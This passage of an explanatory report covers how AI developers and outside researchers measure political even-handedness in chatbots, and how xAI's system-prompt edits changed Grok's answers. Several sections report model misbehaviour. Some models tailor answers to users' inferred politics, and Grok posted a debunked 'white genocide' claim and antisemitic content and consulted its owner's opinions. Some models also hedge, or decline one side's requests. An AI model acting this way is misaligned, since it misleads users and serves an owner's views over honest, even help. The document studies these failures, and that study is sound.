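The second method is the system prompt on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that people on that side would recognise and support. Anthropic says the system prompt makes a substantial difference but is not foolproof.

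The scores were higher by 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results with and without the system prompt. Without it, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and refused 2.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position, which Mythos 5 had handled less evenly.

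With Claude.ai's system prompt, Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models, so it improved mostly in how it behaves without instructions. This improvement matters most for other companies' products, whose system prompts may not cover politics.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That report deserves some caution because The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run website. It also says the Anthropic pages it consulted did not give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result.

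If the 99% comes from the same 1,350 pairs, each model failed only about 14 of them. When every new model scores this high, the test can still detect a model that gets worse, but it can no longer show much improvement. Scores from different months are also not strictly comparable, because Anthropic updates the evaluation, which changes the figures for older models.

### Models grading models

Both companies used one of their own models to grade their products. A grader with the same slant as the model it grades might miss a one-sided answer or give higher scores to answers in its own style. OpenAI checked its grader against its reference answers but did not publish how often the grader was right. The 30% improvement therefore depends on GPT-5 thinking's grading of itself and three related models.

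Anthropic published more than OpenAI. It had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 regrade each model's answers to 250 prompts, using the same instructions as the original grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks. Most pairs were even-handed, so two graders who nearly always answered "C" would agree very often without reading anything carefully. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

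$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, kappa was 0.55. Given their 92% agreement, this implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance alone, and that they achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on that. For the two Claude models, kappa was 0.76. Anthropic calls both values moderate and argues that the human figure is a fairer standard.

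Agreement between grader models is a fair measure of consistency, but consistent graders can all be wrong. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could miss the same biases. The lower agreement between people may also be informative. If a liberal and a conservative disagree about which healthcare essay is better, as partisans did about the news from Beirut, a tester should want to know that and cannot learn it from a single grader model.

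The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read the disputed pairs and reported, in an appendix to the test, that GPT-5 sometimes passed two kinds of pair that Claude failed. In the first kind, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example remarking instead that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. In the second, both answers were useful but one was clearly better argued.

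Claude's reading seems closer to the instructions, which require similar helpfulness as well as a neutral tone. A model that writes the case for the Affordable Care Act, but responds to a request for the case against it with a remark about complexity, has given the second user less help. But Anthropic investigated the dispute itself, and Llama 4's very low score depended partly on how strict the grader was. The dispute is also some evidence against favouritism, because if each grader had mainly favoured its own company's model, the largest gap should have been over Claude or GPT-5, not over a model from Meta.

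The measure of opposing perspectives is less robust. To make Claude's verdicts match GPT-5's in this comparison, Anthropic had to lower Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, but it kept 0.5 for the published scores. The 46% for Opus 4.1 is therefore useful for comparing it with other models scored under the same rule, but it is not an absolute measure of how many answers acknowledged the other side.

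Anthropic also points out that any such test has to choose how strict to be. Hardly any pair would pass if both answers had to use the word "although" in the same place, but a grader that compared only length would miss an essay that was just as long but much less persuasive. This is a good reason for the grader to use judgement, but it means the score reflects that judgement as well as the model's behaviour.

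### Calm questions about American politics

A commenter on the forum Hacker News said the prompts in Anthropic's test felt "very calm and rational", like exam questions. Typical openings are "Explain why some believe" and "Convince me that", phrasing that people who are angry about politics seldom use.

OpenAI's results suggest that the complaint matters, because its models were close to objective on calm questions but less so on charged ones. Stray and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to rate answers to loaded questions. A high score on Anthropic's pairs is therefore good evidence of neutrality on polite requests but weaker evidence of neutrality on heated ones. OpenAI says its calm questions resemble typical use of ChatGPT, which is probably true. But sycophantic answers may be especially likely to harden the views of users who write in anger.

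Anthropic's test also covers only single replies to short prompts, so it would miss a model that starts an argument balanced but gradually adopts the user's position over twenty messages. Anthropic lists this among the test's limitations.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the topics come mainly from current US debates and that each pair of prompts counts equally. A lopsided answer about abortion therefore lowers the score no more than one about an issue few voters have heard of. Anthropic suggests that a better test might weight topics by how much the public cares about them. The score would then better reflect what users experience, but the test would give less protection to people whose main concern is unpopular or obscure.

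OpenAI says early results show that the main axes of bias are consistent outside the United States. This means that models go wrong in the same ways elsewhere, for example by giving opinions or leaving out a side. The results do not show that models do so equally often, or that a grader familiar with American politics would notice when an answer neglected a particular Swedish party.

### Where a model lands when pressed

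Convovo's study of the midterm races suggested that a model can help both sides equally and still prefer one. Anthropic's test includes questions about the model's own opinion, such as whether it would support a policy, but the grader compares how well the two answers are argued. A model that said "yes" to every liberal proposal and "no" to every conservative one could pass if it argued both answers equally well.

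OpenAI's test is better at catching this because it penalises any political opinion that the model presents as its own. The two methods are therefore most informative together. A model that did well on both would help each side equally and keep its preferences out of ordinary answers, but it might still show preferences when a user insisted on a choice.

The companies reasonably reply that users rarely insist. OpenAI criticises multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on a political map, because they cover only a small part of everyday use. Anthropic found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. Its analysis covered 250,000 conversations from one week, so the estimate is based on at most 25 requests.

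Anthropic's later account of the midterms somewhat weakens that reply. It reports that most users still wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options, or for a decision, in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about those contests and often have no party label to guide them. A model's preference could therefore have more influence there than in a well-known Senate race, even though few people ask.

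### Breaches, repeat tests and remedies

A claim of neutrality can be credible only if outsiders can show when it fails, and both companies have made that easier. A critic can show that ChatGPT voiced an opinion, or that Claude wrote a better essay for one side. But neither company has said how many such failures would make its claim false. Anthropic published scores of 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 without saying what score separates a neutral model from a biased one. A buyer that required neutrality, as the US government now does, would have to set that threshold itself.

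Anthropic makes outside testing much easier than OpenAI does. OpenAI published enough for outsiders to imitate its test, but they can't check its results. Anthropic's licence lets anyone copy and change its published prompts and grading instructions. A sceptic can replace Claude with another grader, count how often each side wins the uneven pairs, or rewrite the prompts in angrier language. The main drawback of publishing a test is that developers can train their models on it, so outsiders should also write new pairs.

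Neither company offers a way to appeal to an outside body. Eleven days after publishing its test, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's score for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35% and noted the change on the page. It deserves credit for correcting the score openly, but it alone decided whether to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it was working with three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression and political conversations. It described their contribution as feedback and input, which it can reject. OpenAI hopes that publishing its methods will help it "hold [itself] accountable", but it still rules on complaints about its own product. The BBC does the same, but its complainants can appeal to Ofcom, and OpenAI has no equivalent regulator.

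## What outside audits find, and why they disagree

Anyone can audit OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by testing them systematically without the companies' involvement. Researchers published many political audits in 2026, and most found that models lean left or treat the two sides unequally, but they disagree about which models do it most. On Anthropic's own test in 2025, GPT-5 scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four models, and GPT-5 came first.

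### Who seems to be asking

Many audits give a model an opinion survey and score its answers as a pollster would score a person's. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the answers depend on who seems to be asking. They gave six models three questionnaires: the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's national surveys. They collected 30,990 responses in all.

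Pew's surveys record how Democrats and Republicans answered each question, so Törnberg and Schimmel could calculate which party a model's answer was closer to. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes is 0.2 away from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the six models were closer to the Democrats 70% to 77% of the time.

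Törnberg and Schimmel then put one sentence in front of each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to the Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the sentence said "progressive Democrat" instead, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points, to between 85% and 93%.

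Measured by distance from each party's answers, the models moved eight times as far to the right as to the left. But a model that starts at 75% can rise by only 25 points and fall by 75. If it rises to 89% for a progressive and falls to 30% for a conservative, it has covered 56% of the possible rise and 60% of the possible fall. The difference is therefore poor evidence that models are more sycophantic toward conservatives, and Törnberg and Schimmel also think this ceiling explains it.

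The paper also makes the bolder claim that models lean left in audits partly because they infer that the auditor wants liberal answers and respond accordingly. When asked which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" on 30 very divisive questions, with no identity stated for that person, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked separately to describe the person, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar in 94% of replies.

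This evidence is less convincing, because a model that favours an answer may assume that the other person wants it too. The models also placed the person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. And their answers hardly changed when the person was a student doing homework, "an ordinary American" or a retiree. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. The retiree and the ordinary American both mentioned a survey, so the models may still have answered as if to a pollster. But the lean is probably a default that most users would get and that the models drop for people who say they are conservative.

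Another possibility is that the models read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play one. That may explain part of the shift, but probably not all of it, because the answers also moved right, though less far, when the person asking was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A model is unlikely to read that as an instruction to role-play.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of users' political identities and opinions separately. The researchers gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas and asked for a comment of up to 200 words. Prompts also included a political profile of the user, an opinion from the user, both or neither. Some models were swayed more by opinions and others more by profiles. An audit that only adds "I'm a conservative" could therefore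 miss sycophancy in a model that ignores labels but is swayed by a heated argument.

A left-leaning questionnaire score doesn't show that a chatbot gives conservatives liberal answers. But developers can't cite the same results as evidence of neutrality, because a model that tailors its answers to each user's politics isn't neutral.

### A score in the centre may mean nothing

The Political Compass test scores people from −10 to +10 on two scales, economic left to right and socially libertarian to authoritarian. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They also varied the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the options, sampling 300 combinations at a time.

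The larger models leaned left and libertarian, as in earlier studies. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is small on a 20-point scale but enough to move a model near the middle to the other side.

A model's answering habits can affect its score more than its opinions do. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one, so it would look distinctly authoritarian even though its answers didn't depend on the statements. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements that express a right-wing view and 20 that express a left-wing one, so a model that tends to agree will look more conservative than it is. The left lean they found is more credible because it appeared despite this bias.

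Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and labels in turn so that any tendency to choose answers by position would cancel out. A model that ignores the statements then scores about zero on both scales. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored about zero on both, and its individual answers pointed left and libertarian half the time, as random answers would. A developer couldn't use such a score as proof of balance, because a model that can't take the test can get the same score.

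When the Qwen models reasoned at length before choosing, their economic scores were 1.91 points further left than when they picked an option directly. Only 12 combinations per model matched exactly, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But the difference is another reason to doubt that multiple-choice scores describe how a chatbot behaves in conversation.

### Covert bias in matched requests

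Phan and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, studied written answers instead. They looked for covert political bias, meaning unequal treatment that is hard to notice in any single answer. They matched 50 left-coded subjects with 50 right-coded ones, for example Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They used five request templates to ask models to explain or argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, which made 1,000 pairs of requests.

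In one example, when asked to attack Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote criticism under ten headings, from abuse in churches to political authoritarianism. It declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and aimed most of its criticism at particular laws, movements and interpretations. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to score the answers in two ways. For sentiment consistency, the grader read both answers together, looked for differences in tone and framing, and checked them against a list of 38 techniques, such as hedging only the facts that help one side. For helpfulness consistency, it read each answer alone and rated it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

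A model could score well on either measure alone and still do poorly on the other. Answering every request with the same cautious summary of both sides would keep its tone consistent but make it unhelpful, while a model that fully engaged with every request would be helpful but might still write more warmly about one side. Phan and colleagues therefore report both scores and their average.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, however. The score averages individual answers, so a model that fully helped with every left-coded request and refused every right-coded one would score about 50%, the same as a model that partly helped with every request. Only the sentiment score compares the two sides, and it doesn't show which side a model favours.

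| Model | Average | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0% | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 36.3% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
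| Qwen3-14B, after training | 78.3% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Two versions of Grok came first and last among the seven leading models, 19 points apart. Scores also showed no steady trend across versions, since Grok 4 scored 50.5% and Grok 4.2 scored 60.1%. An audit's result therefore applies only to the version tested, and xAI could not fairly cite Grok 4.1 Fast's result in defence of Grok 4.3.

The wording of the request mattered almost as much. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% for sentiment consistency on requests that began "Argue that" but only 18% on plain "Tell me how" requests. When the testers added "Don't hold back!" to the plain version, it scored 40%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the seven models on the plain version, at 45%. If the audit had used only one template, it could have ranked Grok 4.1 Fast first or fourth on this measure, depending on which one it used.

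### Are the pairs true counterparts?

Anthropic's pairs mostly take opposite sides of one question, such as whether a health law works. Phan and colleagues' pairs apply the same question to two different subjects, which an honest writer may have good reasons to treat differently.

Socialism and capitalism are a fairly good pair, since people often argue for one against the other. But most rich countries have some form of capitalist economy, while "socialism" can mean anything from Soviet central planning to a generous welfare state. An accurate answer about socialism may need a paragraph of definitions that an answer about capitalism doesn't, and the grader could count that paragraph as extra hedging.

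Worse pairs on the list include affirmative action and meritocracy, empathy and logic, and systemic racism and rugged individualism. People on the left don't think systemic racism is good, so asking a model to explain how good it is isn't equivalent to asking it to praise rugged individualism. A model should respond differently to the two requests, but it may lose points on the test for doing so.

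An audit that required models to treat unequal subjects equally would reward false balance. Phan and colleagues include false balance among their 38 techniques, but leave the grader to decide which differences the evidence justifies. So a perfect score isn't clearly the right goal, and a score of 47% doesn't mean that a model was biased in more than half of its answers.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual scores, because every model was tested on the same imperfectly matched pairs. Auditors could improve the pairs by asking people on both sides, before testing any model, whether each pair is a fair match.

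### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, to treat the sides more alike. They used about 1,000 prompts on topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. For half of the prompts, such as requests to explain how good or bad a policy is, training rewarded helpful answers.

The other half of the prompts were requests to "tell me about" a topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written two sample answers to each prompt, one subtly slanted to the left and one to the right. It then graded the trained model's answers by where they fell between the two. An answer in the middle earned 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2, and a heavily slanted one 1. The training multiplied these points by 3 if the answer was properly helpful, by 1 if it was noncommittal, and by 0 if it was useless.

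A balanced, helpful answer earned 12 points, a slightly slanted but helpful one earned 6, and a balanced but evasive one earned 4. The model therefore lost more points for evasiveness than for a slight slant.

The model's average score rose from 36.3% to 78.3%, above every leading model in the comparison. This result is partly unsurprising, because the training prompts resembled the test and the other models had no such training. Anthropic's paired prompts are better evidence because they differ from the training prompts, and on these the model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

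This weakens the excuse that the training text makes unequal treatment unavoidable. But the method reproduces any unfairness in the sample answers. If the left-wing samples were more extreme than the right-wing ones, the midpoint would lean left, and the model would learn to treat that midpoint as balanced.

Instructions alone had less effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions Anthropic uses on Claude.ai, its sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The instructions seem to have made Claude fairer in tone by making it more guarded.

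### Other languages and other parties

These audits mostly concern American politics in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. Each model wrote passages for, against and neutral on each topic in each language, about 74,000 in all. The study then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against.

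Systematic variation made up only 12% of the total, and language explained about five times as much of it as the choice of model. The other 88% was variation among passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language, which the researchers attribute mainly to how they worded each request. Neutral passages about democracy leaned furthest towards the case for it in Arabic and furthest against it in Japanese, but no language was consistently more favourable than another across topics. A developer therefore could not correct the differences by adjusting each language by a fixed amount.

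Amayuelas and colleagues also applied Anthropic's grading instructions to 12,318 pairs of passages for and against each subject. The grader rated 85.5% of the pairs even-handed, but only 60% to 75% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. Where the help was unequal, the models favored the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side.

The topics include military operations and crime prevention, so the supporting side is not always the left-wing one. On the three worst topics, though, it is the side that American liberals more often take. The result could therefore reflect a left lean, a general reluctance to argue against things that sound good, or both. One template, for example, asks for arguments against "gender equality" itself, which few politicians in either American party would want to make.

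In a multiparty system, an auditor can test whether a model treats each party fairly. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Polistemics* for seven German and eight Dutch parties that stood in the 2025 elections. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage about a party's position and asked what the party's position was. They then removed the passage, made it vague, or added a contradictory one, to see whether the models would express uncertainty.

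A panel of three smaller models graded the answers for accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence. In the German test, Claude scored 91.8% overall, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. The tested models averaged 97% when the evidence was clear and 80% when it was contradictory. Their failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer, which suggests that they were filling gaps with prior associations with the party.

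The models also softened the parties' language. A summary that says a party has concerns about something it wants to abolish understates the party's position, even though the mild wording may look neutral. Softening every party's language by the same amount would still put the parties with the most forceful positions at the greatest disadvantage.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) compares models' votes on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions with parties' actual votes. The researchers used every motion from a given period, so they did not have to choose the questions. The models were generally centre-left and biased against right-wing conservative parties. On social questions in the Netherlands, however, they were closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties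 than to progressive ones, so whether a model counts as "left-leaning" depends on the scale used.

Most of the models in that study were small and are now old. They also had to vote without discussion, and a model that tends to answer "for" would resemble whichever parties support the most motions. The method is promising for a developer that wants to claim neutrality in a particular country, but these results provide little evidence about current chatbots.

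### Why the rankings differ

The table shows how four model families ranked on tests of matched requests. The model versions differ between columns, and so do the other models in each comparison.

| Family | Anthropic's pairs, 2025 (6 models) | Phan and colleagues' pairs (7 leading models) | Anthropic's pairs, run by Phan and colleagues (5 leading models) | Amayuelas and colleagues' pairs (11 models) |
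|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1st | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| Grok | 2nd | 1st and 7th | 5th | 4th |
| Claude | 3rd and 4th | 6th | Joint 2nd | 7th |
| GPT | 5th | 2nd | Joint 2nd | 6th |

Auditors disagree partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's grader checks whether two answers are similarly good, so two equally hedged essays can pass. Phan and colleagues deduct points for hedging, which Claude does often. This helps explain why Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on Anthropic's test and 44.4% on theirs, while GPT-5 scored 89% and 64.7%.

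Results differ even more between tests of how evenly a model treats the two sides and tests of its own political position. Phan and colleagues also had models choose between policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with simulated American politicians. Bernie Sanders was at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 and Grok 4.3 at +3.0. Grok 4.3 was the closest of the three models to the middle, although it treated matched subjects less consistently than the other two.

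Results also depend on the request itself, including who seems to send it, what language it is in, and what instructions the developer adds. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's pairs in 2025, and Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues ran them. But the two models scored almost the same on Phan and colleagues' own pairs. Anthropic had tested Grok 4 with xAI's system prompt, while Phan and colleagues seem to have tested Grok 4.3 without a system prompt, and the graders differed too. Without a rerun that changes one of these at a time, nobody can tell how much of the 43-point drop is due to the model.

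The choice of grader can also change the order. Phan and colleagues had four models grade the same answers from six leading models. GPT-5.5 ranked first of the six when it graded the answers itself and fourth under each of the other three graders. Bias toward a model's own answers does not explain all the differences, because Claude Opus 4.7 ranked itself last. The top four scores were also close, so a small change in a grader's strictness could reorder them. The trained Qwen model came first under every grader, so that result is much more robust than the order of the rest.

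Amayuelas and colleagues found larger differences between graders. On the same pairs, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% as even-handed and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% as even-handed. The researchers read 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of those pairs, the model being tested had listed the arguments a user asked for and then rebutted each one, and GPT-5.4-mini still counted this as equal help. Command-A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders did, so the researchers rejected it as a grader.

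### What would make an audit count

With so many tests available, almost any developer can cite one that its model did well on, and almost any critic can cite one that it did badly on. To prevent this, auditors should publish their plan before they see any answers. It should state:

- which kind of neutrality they are testing, and what result would count as a failure
- the exact model version, whether they are using the consumer app or the developer interface, and the system prompt
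- every request, with evidence that people on both sides accept the pairs as fair
- the identities and opinions that users will reveal, always including one from each side and none at all
- the languages, the number of wordings and the number of repeats
- the graders, their instructions, and how the auditors will check them against human readers

Audits need repeated samples because single answers vary so much. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, ten passages for each combination of model, language and topic gave a reliable overall pattern, but were too few for a reliable result on any one combination, such as GPT-5.4-mini on immigration in Greek.

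After an audit, the auditors should release the models' answers and the results from every grader, including graders they rejected. They should also report which side got the better answer in each unequal pair, since an overall consistency score doesn't show this.

A finding of bias would count against a developer if the lean persisted across wordings, graders and fairly matched pairs of requests, in the product the developer called neutral. If three graders all found that ChatGPT wrote clearly better speeches against photo identification than for it, however the testers phrased the request, OpenAI could hardly blame the method. If the lean appeared only in forced multiple-choice answers, OpenAI could reasonably reply that the audit had tested something OpenAI never promised.

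A good result should count in the developer's favour only if the test could have gone badly. Questions the company had never seen would meet that condition, particularly if some came from its critics. A score of 98% on prompts that have been public for a year is weaker evidence.

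## Grok and the owner's power to change a model's politics

An audit can go out of date overnight, because a developer can change a model's answers by editing a few lines of text. xAI has done this several times with Grok, sometimes soon after Elon Musk complained publicly about an answer. These episodes make Grok the best-documented case of a developer changing a model's politics.

### An edit about South Africa

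Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X, Musk's social network. Users who asked about unrelated subjects began getting replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked claim that the country's white people are being systematically killed. xAI stopped the replies within hours but took more than a day to explain them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

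In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that had told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company did not name the person responsible or disclose the wording of the change. When users asked Grok for the wording, it gave one, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a model can invent such details.

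xAI had blamed an employee three months earlier too, for the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes the sceptical reaction to a second such explanation. Musk had also promoted the claim about South Africa himself, though nobody has shown that he ordered the edit. Even if xAI's account is complete, it is damaging, because it means that one employee could change the politics of a widely used product without anyone's approval.

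The edit was easy to notice because it affected replies to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have taken the replies for Grok's ordinary answers. xAI promised stricter checks on changes and constant monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

### Answers that Musk disputed

In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. After a user complained, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok to be willing to make "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

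The Decoder reports that New York Times reporters asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to say without neutral statistics when using the prompt from mid-May, but with the July prompt it answered that the data pointed to the left.

Musk intervened again on 10 July, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning," he wrote, according to Latin Times' *Musk rails against own idiotic AI chatbot model declaring misinformation biggest threat*. New England Public Media (2025) reported that Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, which is Musk's view.

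One changed answer could be due to chance, but the Times examined thousands. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's report that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok had moved left on about a third, mostly questions about social issues such as abortion. xAI could evidently change Grok's politics quickly, but not very precisely.

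### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The account stopped posting text that afternoon. Grok also insulted foreign politicians. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

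Many people already suspected the line about politically incorrect claims, which they could read in the published prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought this instruction and Grok's training had both probably contributed. xAI removed the line that day. Musk gave a different explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI later blamed something else again. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports its account of an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally reactivated some old instructions for 16 hours. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the update also made Grok draw on users' existing posts,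 including extremist ones.

The programmer Simon Willison could not find the old instruction in xAI's published prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he notes that xAI updated the collection by hand and suggests that it publish every new prompt automatically. If xAI's explanation is right, outsiders who relied on the published prompt blamed the wrong line.

The correction to Grok's politics was also brief. By 15 July, xAI had restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

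### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. On 10 July the AI researcher Jeremy Howard posted evidence that it consulted Musk's posts before answering contentious questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he bought a subscription and reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". In another user's test, it looked for its own earlier statements instead and replied "Palestine".

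When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and set out both sides' arguments in a table. Grok seems to have searched for Musk's views only when asked for its own opinion. TechCrunch journalists also saw it search for his views on immigration and abortion, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*.

Nothing in the system prompt told Grok to do this. The prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so consulted Musk's views when it had to give an opinion. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, five days after Howard's post. The company added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The Decoder found a developer's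 comment acknowledging that deferring to Musk was wrong for a truth-seeking AI.

This is the episode that reflects best on xAI, because the company stated a clear standard, applied it against its owner's influence and published the wording. But it is also a warning for any company with a famous owner, because a model can learn to defer to that person without being told to. Grok still contradicts Musk at times. In November 2026, it criticised him on X over a person he associated with (Landymore, 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*).

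### What a published prompt shows

A system prompt is like a manager's written instructions, the kind of evidence the FCC required to prove news distortion. If the developer publishes every version of the prompt, outsiders can see what it told the model to do and when.

They can also test what difference the instructions made. The Times put the same questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the instructions, and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is strong evidence that xAI's instructions, and not just its training data, caused the slant in the public version. Auditors who test only the finished product cannot tell whether a slant comes from the instructions or the training data.

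A prompt does not show what the developer did during training. A company could train a model to prefer one party's arguments, then publish a prompt with instructions to be balanced. xAI did not disclose Grok 4's training data or methods at its release, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX's employees that Grok would learn from their work and called them its "parents" (Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*). That plan may have nothing to do with politics, but if it did affect Grok's politics, nobody could tell from the prompt.

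The instruction about misinformation shows how hard it can be to trace a change in a model's answers to its cause. xAI withdrew the instruction in February 2025, about a day after the first reports, and Grok could again name Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. By April, its answers no longer named them and described the biggest source as difficult to identify, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The cautious answer may be more accurate, since ranking the spreaders would require a lot of data. But it also suits Musk, and outsiders could not tell whether concern for accuracy or for his interests had led to the change.

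xAI's publication of prompts seems to have lapsed as well. In September 2026 SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed the last update to the prompt collection as 18 November 2025, though the company had updated other projects that month. Unless every model since then has used the same prompt, which is unlikely, the collection no longer describes the current Grok. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

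### The sources behind Grok's election picks

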